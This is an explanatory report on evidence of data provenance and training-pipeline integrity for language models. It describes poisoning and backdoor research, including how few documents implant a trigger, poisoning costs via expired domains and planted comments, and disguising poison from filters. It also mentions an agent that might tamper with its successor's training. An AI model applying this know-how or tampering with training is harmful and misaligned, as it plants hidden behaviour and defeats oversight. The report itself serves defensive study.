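# Evidence of Data Provenance and Training Pipeline Integrity for Machine Learning Systems

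## The training pipeline and the five claims to be shown

A machine learning system is software that learns its behaviour from data. Programmers write the code that does the learning, but nobody writes the rules by which a chatbot answers a question or a fraud detector flags a payment. If some of the data is bad, or if somebody interferes with the learning, the finished system can have a fault that a reviewer cannot trace to any line of code. Evidence of data provenance and training pipeline integrity lets a developer show that this did not happen, in a form that a customer, regulator or court can check. Provenance is the recorded history of where data or a model came from and what people did to it. Integrity means that nobody altered it without authorisation. The training pipeline is the series of steps from collecting the data to running the model.

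Most of the difficulty concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Each is a network of simple calculating units. What the model has learned is stored in its weights, often many billions of numbers that set how strongly one unit affects the next. During training, the model processes the data in small batches. After each batch, an algorithm measures the model's errors and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce them. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, throughout training.

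### The stages, and who can change what

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, divides the making of a general-purpose AI system into six stages that overlap in practice.

Developers first collect and curate data, gathering enormous numbers of examples from across the internet, removing duplicates and filtering out harmful material. Anyone who can put a page on the web therefore has some influence over the model. The US National Security Agency's *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance written with US and foreign partner agencies, describes curated datasets that point to material on other people's websites. Some of those websites' domains have expired, and whoever buys one controls what later downloaders of the dataset receive from it. Buying enough domains to poison such a dataset often costs roughly $1,000, and for the image collection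 COYO-700M it cost as little as $60.

However, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out in *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), that an outside attacker cannot control whether the planted text survives filtering, enters the training set or has the intended effect. Even so, in one set of experiments 250 malicious documents were enough to give models a backdoor, meaning a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is in the input.

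Developers also buy data, which can be compromised at the vendor. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reported a breach at Mercor, which recruits experts in medicine, law and other fields to help produce training data for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Attackers had planted malicious code in LiteLLM, an open-source library that thousands of companies use. Her article describes exposed and allegedly stolen data but does not show that anyone altered a dataset. Still, an intruder with a vendor's credentials may be able to change its files as well as copy them, and the vendor's customers would have little way of detecting the changes.

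The next stage, pre-training, runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge. The people who can influence it are mostly the developer's own engineers, who write the training code, choose the settings and can access the checkpoints. The maintainers of the software frameworks that the code depends on can also influence it, as can the computing provider if the developer rents its machines.

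Developers then adjust the base model in post-training, which includes fine-tuning (further training on smaller, chosen datasets) and reinforcement learning (rewarding outputs that people or automatic checks approve of). Annotators write example answers and rate outputs, so a dishonest annotator can teach the model something false. Mondaq's *Poisoned At The Source*, legal guidance for Nigerian businesses, gives the example of someone who marks fraudulent transactions as legitimate until the model learns to let fraud through. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies vet post-training data less strictly than web data. An insider can also study the filters and write poisoned data designed to pass them.

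System integration turns the model into a product by adding a chat interface, tools, content filters and a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message). An engineer with access to these settings can alter the product's behaviour without changing the model's weights.

At deployment, the developer either runs the system itself or publishes the weights for others to download, usually through a hosting site. Whoever controls the site, or an account on it, can replace the file. In *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) cite the discovery of 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face, the best-known hosting site. Any of these tokens might have let a stranger upload a model under someone else's name. In July 2026, Hugging Face suffered an intrusion into its production systems. Its *Security incident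 disclosure* (2026) reported access to some internal datasets and credentials but no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. Parts of the company's assessment were still under way when it published the disclosure.

Monitoring and updates follow release, often with more fine-tuning on user activity. Each update raises the earlier questions again, so the NSA guidance calls for new verification whenever new data or user feedback enters the model.

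People no longer do all of this by hand. AI agents, meaning models that use tools and act over many steps with little supervision, write code at the leading AI companies, and many of those companies aim to automate AI research. Banerjee and Aarne warn that an agent with goals of its own would have ample opportunity to tamper with its successor's training, though they judge that current models lack the intelligence and awareness to do so. The Hugging Face intrusion weakens that reassurance somewhat because, by the company's account, an autonomous agent system carried it out from end to end. This is evidence of technical skill, though not of secret goals.

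### Contamination, poisoning and tampering

Contamination is harmful material in the training data, whether it got there by accident or on purpose. In one accidental case, xAI trained its model Grok 4 on posts from the social network X that contained many jailbreaks (texts that make a model drop its safety rules) by a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator. Banerjee wrote, in an essay that preceded the IAPS report, that typing "!Pliny" was then enough to remove the model's safeguards.

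Poisoning is deliberate contamination. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* describes an experiment in which the security lecturer Katie Paxton-Fear needed ten poisoned examples, about an hour and less than $100 to make a downloadable model write code that attackers could exploit.

Tampering is unauthorised change to data, code, weights or settings anywhere in the pipeline:

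- Training code and runs: ByteDance fired an intern for interfering with a training process.
- Weights: the security firm Eclypsium altered a running model through the data-centre hardware beneath it, after which a model told a user with chest pain to stay at home, as Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* relates. The attack needs network access to particular management hardware and certain protections switched off.
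- System prompts: by xAI's own account, someone changed Grok's instructions without authorisation in May 2025.

Mondaq reserves "contamination" for accidental cases, and people who test models use the word for test questions that have leaked into training data. Here it covers harmful material introduced either accidentally or deliberately, because the effect on the model can be the same and the origin is often hard to establish. For example, Banerjee and Aarne state as fact that Pliny placed malicious text in public code repositories and so backdoored another model, DeepSeek R1, citing an account that Pliny co-wrote. But in an earlier essay, Banerjee called the Grok 4 case inadvertent and said he knew of no evidence that Pliny had been secretly poisoning public repositories. Intent would matter to a court, since investigation, legal analysis and remedy all depend on it.

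The IAPS report defines AI integrity as ensuring that AI systems are "free from secret or unauthorized modifications that could compromise their behavior". The word "secret" covers cases that a test of authorisation alone would miss. For example, a chief executive with the power to override security controls could have a hidden loyalty trained into a model with every approval in order. The definition seems to leave out Grok 4, though. As far as anyone has shown, xAI chose that data and nobody modified anything, but the model ended up with a harmful trigger. So a developer who proves integrity still needs separate evidence that the model is free of harmful contamination.

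Banerjee and Aarne divide integrity attacks by their aim. Model sabotage makes a model less capable or slower to run. Model subversion gives it hidden behaviour that serves the attacker. They describe several grades of subversion: a systematic political bias, a backdoor with a trigger, and a "secret loyalty", in which the model schemes for the attacker across many situations without a trigger. They regard secret loyalties as beyond current models. Sabotage tends to show up in performance tests, though Banerjee concedes in his essay that an attack could harm real use without lowering test scores. Political bias is also fairly easy to find, because it appears whenever someone asks a relevant question. A backdoor can stay inactive in every test that lacks its trigger, which is why records of the training process are worth having.

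### Why software checks do not carry over

Software companies have long had to show that nobody slipped something into their products, so it is natural to borrow their methods. Meiklejohn and colleagues compare training data roughly to some of a program's dependencies, the outside components it relies on. Training code corresponds to source code, training to the build (the process that turns source code into a working program), and the trained model to the finished program. This comparison helps identify where an attacker might get in. But software assurance relies heavily on reading the source code and repeating the build, and neither works as it should for a large model.

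The malicious code in LiteLLM spread widely, but once someone discovered it, maintainers could see what it did and remove it within hours. A poisoned model's weights contain no passage of code to read or remove. They are a long list of numbers, none of which is an instruction, and publishing them does not make them readable as code. Researchers can analyse weights and sometimes find signs of a backdoor, but they cannot read the file and report everything the model will do.

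Repeating the build is no easier. Anyone who doubts an open-source program can, with some care, compile the source again and compare the result with the published version. But developing a leading AI system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so hardly anybody will train one again just to check it. Training is also non-deterministic, so a second run would normally give somewhat different weights. Small variations, such as the order in which thousands of chips add up their results, change the outcome. Banerjee and Aarne note that auditors who cannot reproduce a run may struggle to rule out foul play. They expect that storing the weights, settings, random seeds and data batches at every step instead would create major storage bottlenecks.

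Hashes and digital signatures do carry over to machine learning. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and changing even one letter of the file changes the hash. If a developer records a dataset's hash today and calculates it again next year, a match shows that the file is the same. A hash alone does not show who vouched for the file, and someone who can replace both the file and its published hash can do so unnoticed. A digital signature addresses both problems by combining the hash with the signer's secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this file. The NSA guidance recommends that the original data be signed and that whoever revises it sign each revision.

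The same tools work on checkpoints and the final weights. They are the natural defence against a model swap, in which an attacker trains a poisoned model elsewhere and replaces the real one with it, bypassing every precaution taken with the data. They help much less during training, because the weights change at every step and there is no fixed fingerprint to compare them with.

### Process evidence, product evidence and the five claims

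Process evidence is evidence about how a system was made, such as lists of data sources, signed logs, or an auditor's report on who could access the training cluster. Product evidence comes from examining or testing the finished system. Process evidence can cover steps that leave no visible mark on the model, but it is only as reliable as the people and machines that kept the records. Product evidence doesn't require trusting those records, but a tester has to think of the right input or know what to look for in the weights.

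"This model was free of harmful contamination and tampering" sounds like one statement. It is easier to test as five claims:

1. **The record is authentic.** The logs, lists and signatures come from the people or machines named in them, and nobody has altered them since.
2. **The record is complete.** No dataset, fine-tuning run or change of settings is missing from it.
3. **The recorded data was harmless.** Training on it would not teach the model harmful behaviour. This has to be true of the data as a whole, since items that look innocent one by one can do harm in combination.
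4. **The weights came from that data by the stated procedure.** Nobody added a step, skipped one or edited the weights by hand.
5. **The deployed system is that model.** The weights now answering users are the ones in the record, with the recorded system prompt and filters around them.

If all five claims hold and the stated procedure is sound, the original statement follows. Each later section names the claims that its kind of evidence supports. Product evidence bears directly on the conclusion rather than on particular claims. Finding a backdoor in the deployed system shows that something in the chain failed, but not which claim was false. If testers find nothing, the conclusion becomes more likely, by an amount that depends on how good the test was.

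Developers can have strong evidence for some of these claims and still fail on others. Suppose a company buys 50,000 coding examples to fine-tune a programming assistant. The vendor signs the file. The company checks the signature, lists the file in its records, trains on it and nothing else while an outside auditor observes, signs the resulting checkpoint, and compares hashes every hour once the assistant is in use. But one annotator at the vendor wrote ten of the examples so that a certain comment in the user's code makes the assistant produce an exploitable flaw. The company has strong evidence for claims 1, 2, 4 and 5, but claim 3 is false. The signatures are all valid and could not have revealed the poison, because it was already in the file when the vendor signed it. Meiklejohn and colleagues make a similar point about the public logs that record website certificates, where an entry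 ensures that the people concerned can find the certificate and hold the issuer to account, but not that the certificate is good.

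## What inspecting the data can and cannot find

The programming assistant's data file in the example above had a valid signature but contained ten bad examples among 50,000. Inspecting the data is the obvious way to catch them, and it is how developers usually support the third claim, that the recorded data was harmless. Reviewers can read a random sample, or a program can scan the whole dataset and remove whatever looks wrong. Both methods work well on harmful material that is common or already identified, but badly on material that is rare and new. Since 2025, several groups have measured how rare harmful material can be and still change a model.

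### How little poison is enough

Earlier experiments on poisoning assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that is an impractical amount of text, so the model's size seemed to protect it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (weights), and their training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (short words or pieces of longer ones). The researchers inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in each training set and ran every combination three times.

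The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase. To test this, the researchers compared the perplexity of the output (a measure of how unpredictable a text is) with and without the trigger. A rise of 50 meant visibly broken text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016%, or 420,000 tokens, for the 13-billion-parameter model. The attack worked about equally well on both, despite the more than twentyfold difference in share.

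Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a downloadable model from Meta, on data that taught it to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack.

The figure of 250 is easy to over-interpret. The group chose gibberish, a low-stakes behaviour, because they could measure it straight after pre-training. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training, and they write that they demonstrated no complete attack. In a related experiment with a backdoor that switched the model from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Leading developers also train on far more than 260 billion tokens, so applying the figure to their models is an extrapolation.

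Getting 250 documents into a training set is also harder than putting 250 documents online. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much text planted in public comment sections would end up in training data. They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, the public web archive behind most open training sets, and detected comments on 3.4% of them. To avoid harming real sites, they planted their text in stored copies of the pages. Some 71.9% of the planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters of Dolma 3, an open training set. Multiplying the three gives the chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds:

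0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in the training set has to try roughly 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues think automated commenting could manage this, but their estimate rests on one filtering pipeline, and they concede that many sites may have defences against bots that a stored page does not show. They also do not discuss the difference in length between their planted comments, which averaged 37.5 words, and the poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues, which averaged 1,680 tokens. 250 pages with a short comment on each contain much less poisoned text than the 250 documents that produced the backdoor, so the threshold may not apply.

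The effect of poisoned data that gets into training may not last. Graf and colleagues trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. When this text made up 0.1% of the tokens, the largest model's preference for the favoured company rose by 19 percentage points, but only 2.6 points of that increase remained after ordinary instruction tuning (fine-tuning on example conversations). The smallest model kept 7.4 of its 18.6 points, so instruction tuning removed more of the preference from the largest model.

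Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite trend for a more dangerous behaviour. They pre-trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, again with 0.1% poison. They then used clean post-training to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. When a user's request contained a trigger that can occur there naturally, the largest agent issued the attacker's chosen command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, and the smaller agents did so on 51.9% and 13.1%. Without the trigger, the agents almost never issued the command, and the poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on capability tests.

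The two trends may differ because they involve different kinds of behaviour. Instruction tuning covers many opinions and comparisons, so it can remove a mild preference. Clean post-training doesn't elicit the response to one particular trigger, so it does little to overwrite that response. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are simply better at retaining rare associations.

Their result also needed far more than 250 documents: at a rate of 0.1%, the poison amounted to about 500,000. When they cut it to 2,500 and used a different, rarer trigger, the agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20% for the same trigger at the full rate. The 1.4% comes from a single training run, and an agent trained on twenty times as much poison issued the command less often, on 0.8% of prompts, which they attribute to noise. So 2,500 documents, ten times the well-known 250, had only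 a faint effect on a finished agent. Souly and colleagues showed that adding clean data does not stop a simple backdoor from working, which is already a problem for anyone hoping to find the poison by reading the data.

Clean data does dilute another kind of damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, ignored backdoors and asked how much worse a model gets at ordinary text as the poisoned fraction ε grows. In their training runs the relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed a power law:

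Δ ≈ C × ε^a

The larger the exponent a, the faster the damage fades as poison becomes rarer. By standard reasoning, the exponent should be 2. Training on clean data brings the model to a point where error is at a minimum, a little poison shifts it from that point by a distance proportional to ε, and error near a minimum rises with the square of the distance. The researchers proved this for any sufficiently smooth training objective, but the exponents they measured were not whole numbers and changed with model size and training time.

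Their explanation turns on rare examples that carry a lot of information. In a simplified regression problem that they could solve exactly, a cut-off τ limits how much influence any one example can have. Raising τ preserves more of what the rare clean examples teach, but it also gives the poison more leverage. When data is scarce relative to the number of things to learn, the extra error is approximately

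A × τ^(−q) + B × ε × τ²

where q is larger when extreme examples are less common. Choosing the best τ leaves an error proportional to ε^(q/(q+2)). With plentiful data the error is proportional to ε^(2−2/q) instead. For q = 2 the exponents are 1/2 and 1, so cutting the poison a hundredfold cuts the damage tenfold where data is scarce and a hundredfold where it is plentiful. A poisoned example does most harm where few clean examples bear on the same thing. Graf and colleagues raise a practical version of this worry about languages with little text online, where an attacker can more easily make up a sizeable share.

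Extending this regression problem to language models depends on modelling assumptions that the researchers do not settle. If those assumptions are right, larger language models have an exponent between 1 and 2, and small amounts of poisoned data do little harm to general quality.

### What a random sample can show

Suppose a fraction p of the documents in a dataset is bad and a reviewer draws n of them at random. Each draw has a chance of 1 − p of being clean. The chance that all n are clean is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of drawing at least one bad document is

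1 − (1 − p)^n

If 250 documents in a corpus of one billion are bad, p is 0.00000025, and the formula gives about a 0.1% chance that a sample of 4,000 includes at least one of them. Even a reviewer who recognizes every bad document would find none in about 999 out of 1,000 such samples.

A sample of n documents gives a 95% chance when (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, n is approximately 3/p, or 12 million documents. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It also means that a reviewer who reads n documents and finds nothing bad can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n. A clean sample of 4,000 therefore rules out rates above 0.075% at that confidence level, but a corpus of one billion could still contain up to 750,000 bad documents.

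| Bad documents in one billion | Chance that a sample of 4,000 includes at least one | Sample size for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.1% | 12 million |
| 10,000 | 4% | 300,000 |
| 750,000 | 95% | 4,000 |
| 50 million (5%) | practically certain | 59 |

These figures are for a reviewer who recognises every bad document on sight. If the reviewer recognises only half, the required sample doubles. Reviewing 12 million documents at 30 seconds each would take one person 100,000 hours, or about fifty years of full-time work. A single find could still be very valuable, because investigators would then know what to search for in the rest of the corpus.

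Sampling makes more sense for the smaller datasets used in post-training. If ten of 50,000 examples are bad, a sample of 4,000 has about a 55% chance of including at least one, and a team could realistically read the whole set. The reviewers would then have to notice that innocent-looking code contains an exploitable flaw, which calls for a security specialist.

China's standards for generative AI services offered to the public include sampling of training data. The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in force since November 2025, developed from TC260-003, a technical document that the country's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024. The 2024 document requires providers to check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand, and at least 96% must pass. Providers must also run keyword and classifier checks on a random 10% of the data, with a pass rate of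 at least 98%. If more than 5% of a source's content is illegal or harmful, providers may not use that source.

This serves its purpose of limiting the amount of common illegal content. The manual check allows up to 160 failures in 4,000 items. If 5% of a corpus is bad, the expected number of failures is 200, and the corpus will fail the check more than 99 times in 100. If 3% is bad, it will nearly always pass. So 4,000 items are enough to separate a corpus that meets the limit from one that clearly doesn't.

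The same check provides almost no evidence against poisoning. The manual sample would contain none of the 250 poisoned documents 99.9% of the time. The automatic check on 10% of a billion documents would almost certainly include some of them, about 25 on average, but lists of forbidden words are unlikely to match them. Even if all 25 failed the check, the pass rate would stay above 99.99997%. A company that passed could truthfully tell a court that illegal content in its data was below the limit, but it could not use the result to show that nobody had planted a backdoor.

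### Filters and false alarms

A filter examines every document, so it doesn't miss any through random sampling. Its weakness is false alarms. A filter that caught all 250 poisoned documents in a billion and wrongly flagged just 0.1% of the clean ones would flag about a million clean documents, so only about one flag in 4,000 would be right.

How much this matters depends on what the developer does with the flagged documents. Deleting them all removes only 0.1% of the corpus, but the developer then doesn't learn whether the deleted million contained an attack, and so can't warn anyone or look for the attacker's other work. Reading them at 30 seconds each would take about 8,300 hours, or four years for one person. That is a lot of work but possible, and a much better use of time than reading 12 million documents at random. A false alarm rate of 5% would make reading them all impractical, since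 the number of flagged documents would grow to 50 million. Banerjee and Aarne report that many detection techniques do well in controlled settings but remove too much harmless data at scale.

Filters also miss some poisoned documents, and Banerjee and Aarne roughly estimate the consequences in the IAPS report. They imagine a model with 5 trillion parameters, trained on 100 trillion tokens, and a filter that removes 99.9% of poisoned documents. An attacker would have to plant 250,000 documents for 250 to get through. At 1,150 tokens per document, that is about 287 million tokens, or 0.00029% of the corpus. The documents in the experiment behind that token count actually averaged 1,680 tokens, so the attacker would need 420 million tokens, or 0.00042%. That share is still tiny, so the correction doesn't change their conclusion. The conclusion also assumes that 250 documents are enough to poison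 a model almost 400 times larger than any that Souly and colleagues trained.

A more doubtful assumption is that the filter catches the attacker's documents at its average rate. The 99.9% would come from the examples of poison used to test the filter. The rate may be far lower for documents written to look ordinary, as Banerjee and Aarne say elsewhere in their report. If the filter caught half of these, the attacker would need to plant only 500. The estimate can also be too low, because documents by one attacker tend to resemble each other, and a filter that recognises the pattern might remove all 250,000.

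Some evidence suggests that attackers can disguise poisoned data effectively. Hu and colleagues found that poison written as ordinary technical prose produced a stronger backdoor than poison in the form of chat transcripts, even though the prose leaves a filter much less to detect. Banerjee and Aarne cite an attack called Phantom Transfer that defeated a language model acting as a judge, even though the judge had a full description of the attack and of the behaviour to look for. They also cite backdoors that a model acquires by generalising from training data that contains neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

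Standard quality filters are no substitute, because they are designed to remove badly written or repetitive text. In the simulation by Graf and colleagues, 7.2% of pages with natural comments and 5.5% of pages with planted comments passed the filters, a difference the researchers did not consider significant. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. This removed gibberish of the kind Souly and colleagues used, but about two-thirds of the planted false claims came through with their meaning intact, since rewriting is not meant to remove untrue sentences.

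Graf and colleagues propose filters that use the origin of a text as well as its wording. Developers could separate readers' comments from the main text of a page, give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and compare copies of the same page from different dates to see what strangers have added. Banerjee and Aarne recommend checking that a filter works by planting known malicious samples and seeing whether it removes them. A good result shows that nobody has disabled or replaced the filter, but it is little evidence that the filter would catch poison unlike the planted samples.

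### Known images in LAION-5B

Filters work best when someone has already identified the harmful item and put it on a list. In the best-known case, the contamination was accidental. LAION, a German non-profit, released LAION-5B in 2022 as a list of 5.85 billion links to captioned images on the web. Developers downloaded the images and used them to train image generators, including versions of Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the dataset contained 3,226 links to suspected child sexual abuse material. Outside checks confirmed 1,008 of them.

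Thiel could not browse the images because possessing such material is a crime. He started with entries that LAION's own safety classifier had rated as probably unsafe, then used perceptual hashes to compare them with databases of known abuse images. Unlike an ordinary hash, a perceptual hash stays nearly the same when someone resizes or recompresses an image. He could then search the dataset for entries similar to the matches.

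LAION withdrew the dataset that month. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations and the Stanford researchers. Those links made up about four in every ten million entries, so a random sample of 4,000 would have had only a 0.15% chance of including any of them.

But this kind of matching finds only images that an organisation has already catalogued, and close variants of them. LAION could not recall the copies that people had downloaded, and cleaning the list did not change the models already trained on the old version. No comparable catalogue exists for poisoned text, because each attacker can write something new.

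### Harm that is not visible in the content

The harmful material discussed so far was visible to anyone who looked in the right place and could recognise it. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) describe training data that changes a model even though no document in the data relates to the change. They call this effect subliminal learning.

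Their experiments concern distillation, a common way to make cheaper models by training one model, the student, to imitate the output of another, the teacher. The researchers started with two copies of the same model, instructed one to love owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. A filter removed every answer that contained anything except numbers in the right format. They then fine-tuned the other copy on the remaining lists and asked it in many different ways for its favourite animal. It chose the owl 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Students trained on numbers from a teacher without the instruction showed no comparable shift.

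Besides the teacher with a harmless fondness for owls, the researchers used one that gave broadly harmful answers after fine-tuning on insecure computer code. They removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its output. The student still gave harmful answers to about 10% of neutral questions, roughly ten times the rate of the comparison models. In a more realistic version, the teacher wrote out solutions to school mathematics problems, and the researchers discarded any that were wrong or showed signs of bad intent. About 8% of that student's answers were harmful, including some that recommended murder, compared with less than 1% for the comparison models.

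Two findings suggest that the filter did not miss a hint. First, when the researchers placed the same number lists in a model's prompt instead of training on them, the model's preferences did not change, so the lists contain no message that a model can read. Second, a student picked up the trait only if it and the teacher came from the same base model, or from base models that behave very similarly. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed preferences to each other, probably because they share the same starting weights, but other mixed pairs generally did not. If the lists had contained an ordinary reference to owls, any capable model should have been able to learn the preference from them.

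Cloud and colleagues explain this mathematically, and the argument is short if the student learns by reducing squared error. Suppose the teacher's weights have moved a small step d from the starting weights it shares with the student. Its outputs then differ from the student's by approximately J × d, where J is a table of how strongly each output responds to each weight. One small step of imitation moves the student's weights in the direction Jᵀ × J × d. The overlap between this movement and d equals the squared length of J × d, which cannot be negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher whatever the training text is about, except in unusual cases where the overlap is zero. If the two models start from different weights, their tables differ and the argument no longer holds.

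The theorem covers a single small step and doesn't predict how strong the effect will be after thousands of steps. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is fragile. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. In experiments with downloadable models, mainly Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, the effect was weak or absent when the rank was too low or too high, and it disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One student trained on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the same system prompt used in training. With no system prompt, it mentioned them in 12.9%, not far above the untrained model's 8.9%.

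These results suggest that subliminal learning is a poor tool for an attacker who does not control how the developer trains. They may not apply to the OpenAI models that Cloud and colleagues used in most of their experiments, because OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works. The dependence on the system prompt also makes the effect harder for defenders to detect, since a tester who used the wrong prompt would have seen almost nothing. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press release on the original study, includes the researchers' caveat that favourite animals and trees are simple traits. It is not yet known whether more complex traits transfer in the same way.

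Even so, the experiments suggest that whether a dataset is harmful can depend on which model is trained on it. The same list of numbers can change one model's behaviour but not another's, and no reviewer could tell from the numbers which would happen. Cloud and colleagues conclude that safety evaluations may have to examine where models and training data came from, and the processes that produced them, as well as how the model behaves. This matters in practice because developers often have a model attempt many problems and then train it, or its successor, on the successful attempts. If the model had a bad trait at that stage, filtering its answers for correctness might not remove the trait. Banerjee and Aarne therefore want developers to record which model generated each synthetic example, and to take special care with data from the model they are training.

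## Written documentation of data and models

Most of a dataset's history, such as who collected it and what they removed, is lost unless somebody writes it down at the time. For example, nobody could have told from reading the owl-loving model's number lists which model produced them. The earliest standard forms for these records were prose documents for human readers, and the newer ones are structured files that software can search.

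### Datasheets and model cards

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru et al., 2018) proposed that every dataset come with a document like the datasheet for an electronic component. It would explain why the dataset was created, what it contains, how the data was collected, cleaned and labelled, what it is suitable for, how it is distributed and who maintains it. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2019) proposed a similar document for models, describing what a model is for, how well it performs for different groups of people, and its known limitations.

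Both groups worried mainly about unfair or unsuitable use, not tampering, and this is especially clear in model cards. The cards have detailed sections on evaluation, but Mitchell and colleagues accepted that developers might be unable to give details of the training data. Those details would be more useful than evaluation results to someone investigating a possible backdoor.

### Formats that software can read

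A company that uses hundreds of models can't search hundreds of prose documents every time somebody finds a bad dataset. Machine-readable formats put the same information into named fields, so a program can list every affected model.

The Data Provenance Standards are for datasets that pass from one organisation to another. The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, published the first full version in 2024, and the standards body OASIS has since set up a committee to develop them further. The standards have three groups of fields. The source fields identify the dataset and its issuer. The provenance fields record where the data originated, when and how it was generated, and which earlier datasets went into it. The use fields cover the licence, consent, confidentiality and intended purpose.

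Croissant, a metadata format released in 2024 by the industry consortium MLCommons, lists the files in a dataset, gives their hashes and describes how the records are laid out, so that a program can load the data without custom code. This convenience has helped it spread, and Hugging Face generates Croissant files automatically for many of its datasets. However, when a hosting site generates the file, the information about the data's origin is limited to what the uploader provided.

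SPDX and CycloneDX began as formats for software bills of materials (SBOMs), which are inventories of the components in a program. SPDX 3.0, released in 2024, has an AI profile with fields for a model's training, settings, limitations and safety risks. A separate dataset profile covers how people collected and processed the data, its known biases and any sensitive personal information. A "trained on" link connects a model to its datasets. CycloneDX has let authors list models as components since 2023. The entry can include a model card, point to the training datasets and name the model's "ancestors", the models it derives from.

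Both formats also let the author mark a list as complete, incomplete or of unknown completeness, which bears on the second claim, that the record is complete. If an author marks a list of training datasets as complete, a single unlisted dataset would prove the author wrong.

### What goes into an AI bill of materials

An AI bill of materials extends the software inventory to models, datasets and the services around them. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) distinguishes it from a model card, which mainly documents how a model behaves and what it is for. The bill of materials organises information about the supply chain, though much of its content may come from the model card.

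The nearest thing to an agreed list of contents is *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*, which the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published in May. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its counterparts in the other G7 countries wrote it with the European Commission. It is voluntary, and it lists 50 elements in seven clusters:

- Metadata (10 elements): who compiled the bill, when, with what tool and at which stage of development, with the compiler's digital signature.
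- System (9): the system's components, producer and version, and how data flows between the components and to outside services.
- Models (13): each model's name, version, producer, hash, architecture, training methods and licence, and a description of its capabilities, limitations and lineage.
- Datasets (10): each dataset's content, hash, provenance, statistical properties, sensitivity and licence, and the software used to make it.
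- Infrastructure (2): the software needed to run the system, and a link to a hardware inventory if one exists.
- Security (4): protective controls, certifications, the producer's security policy and known vulnerabilities.
- Performance indicators (2): security measures such as robustness to manipulation, and operational ones such as uptime.

The dataset provenance element is the most relevant to contamination. It covers the organisations that contributed the data, how they collected, cleaned and labelled it and, for synthetic data, how they generated it. Each element adds to the minimum contents for ordinary software, which CISA and agencies from many other countries updated in July in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026).

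The list has some gaps that matter for integrity. The base model has no element of its own. Lineage appears as an example of what to put under "Model description", and a general dependencies element covers software that is largely derived from other software, so a developer could fill in every element without naming the base model. Authors may also enter "unknown" for a model's hash if they don't have the file, but then nobody can check which weights the bill describes. None of the 50 elements mentions the system prompt, the part of Grok that xAI reported had been tampered with.

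The Working Group wants organisations to connect the bill of materials to vulnerability scanners and security advisories rather than rely on it alone. This works well for software libraries, because public databases list their known flaws by version, but much less information is available about poisoned datasets.

### The NIST templates

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is drafting a standard for documents that developers release to the public. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) is the first public draft. It was published in July, and NIST took comments until 16 September. NIST plans to submit a revised version to the US committee that takes part in ISO and IEC's work on AI standards. If the committee proposes the draft and the international body accepts it, it will go through the usual process and may change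 considerably. The standard would remain voluntary.

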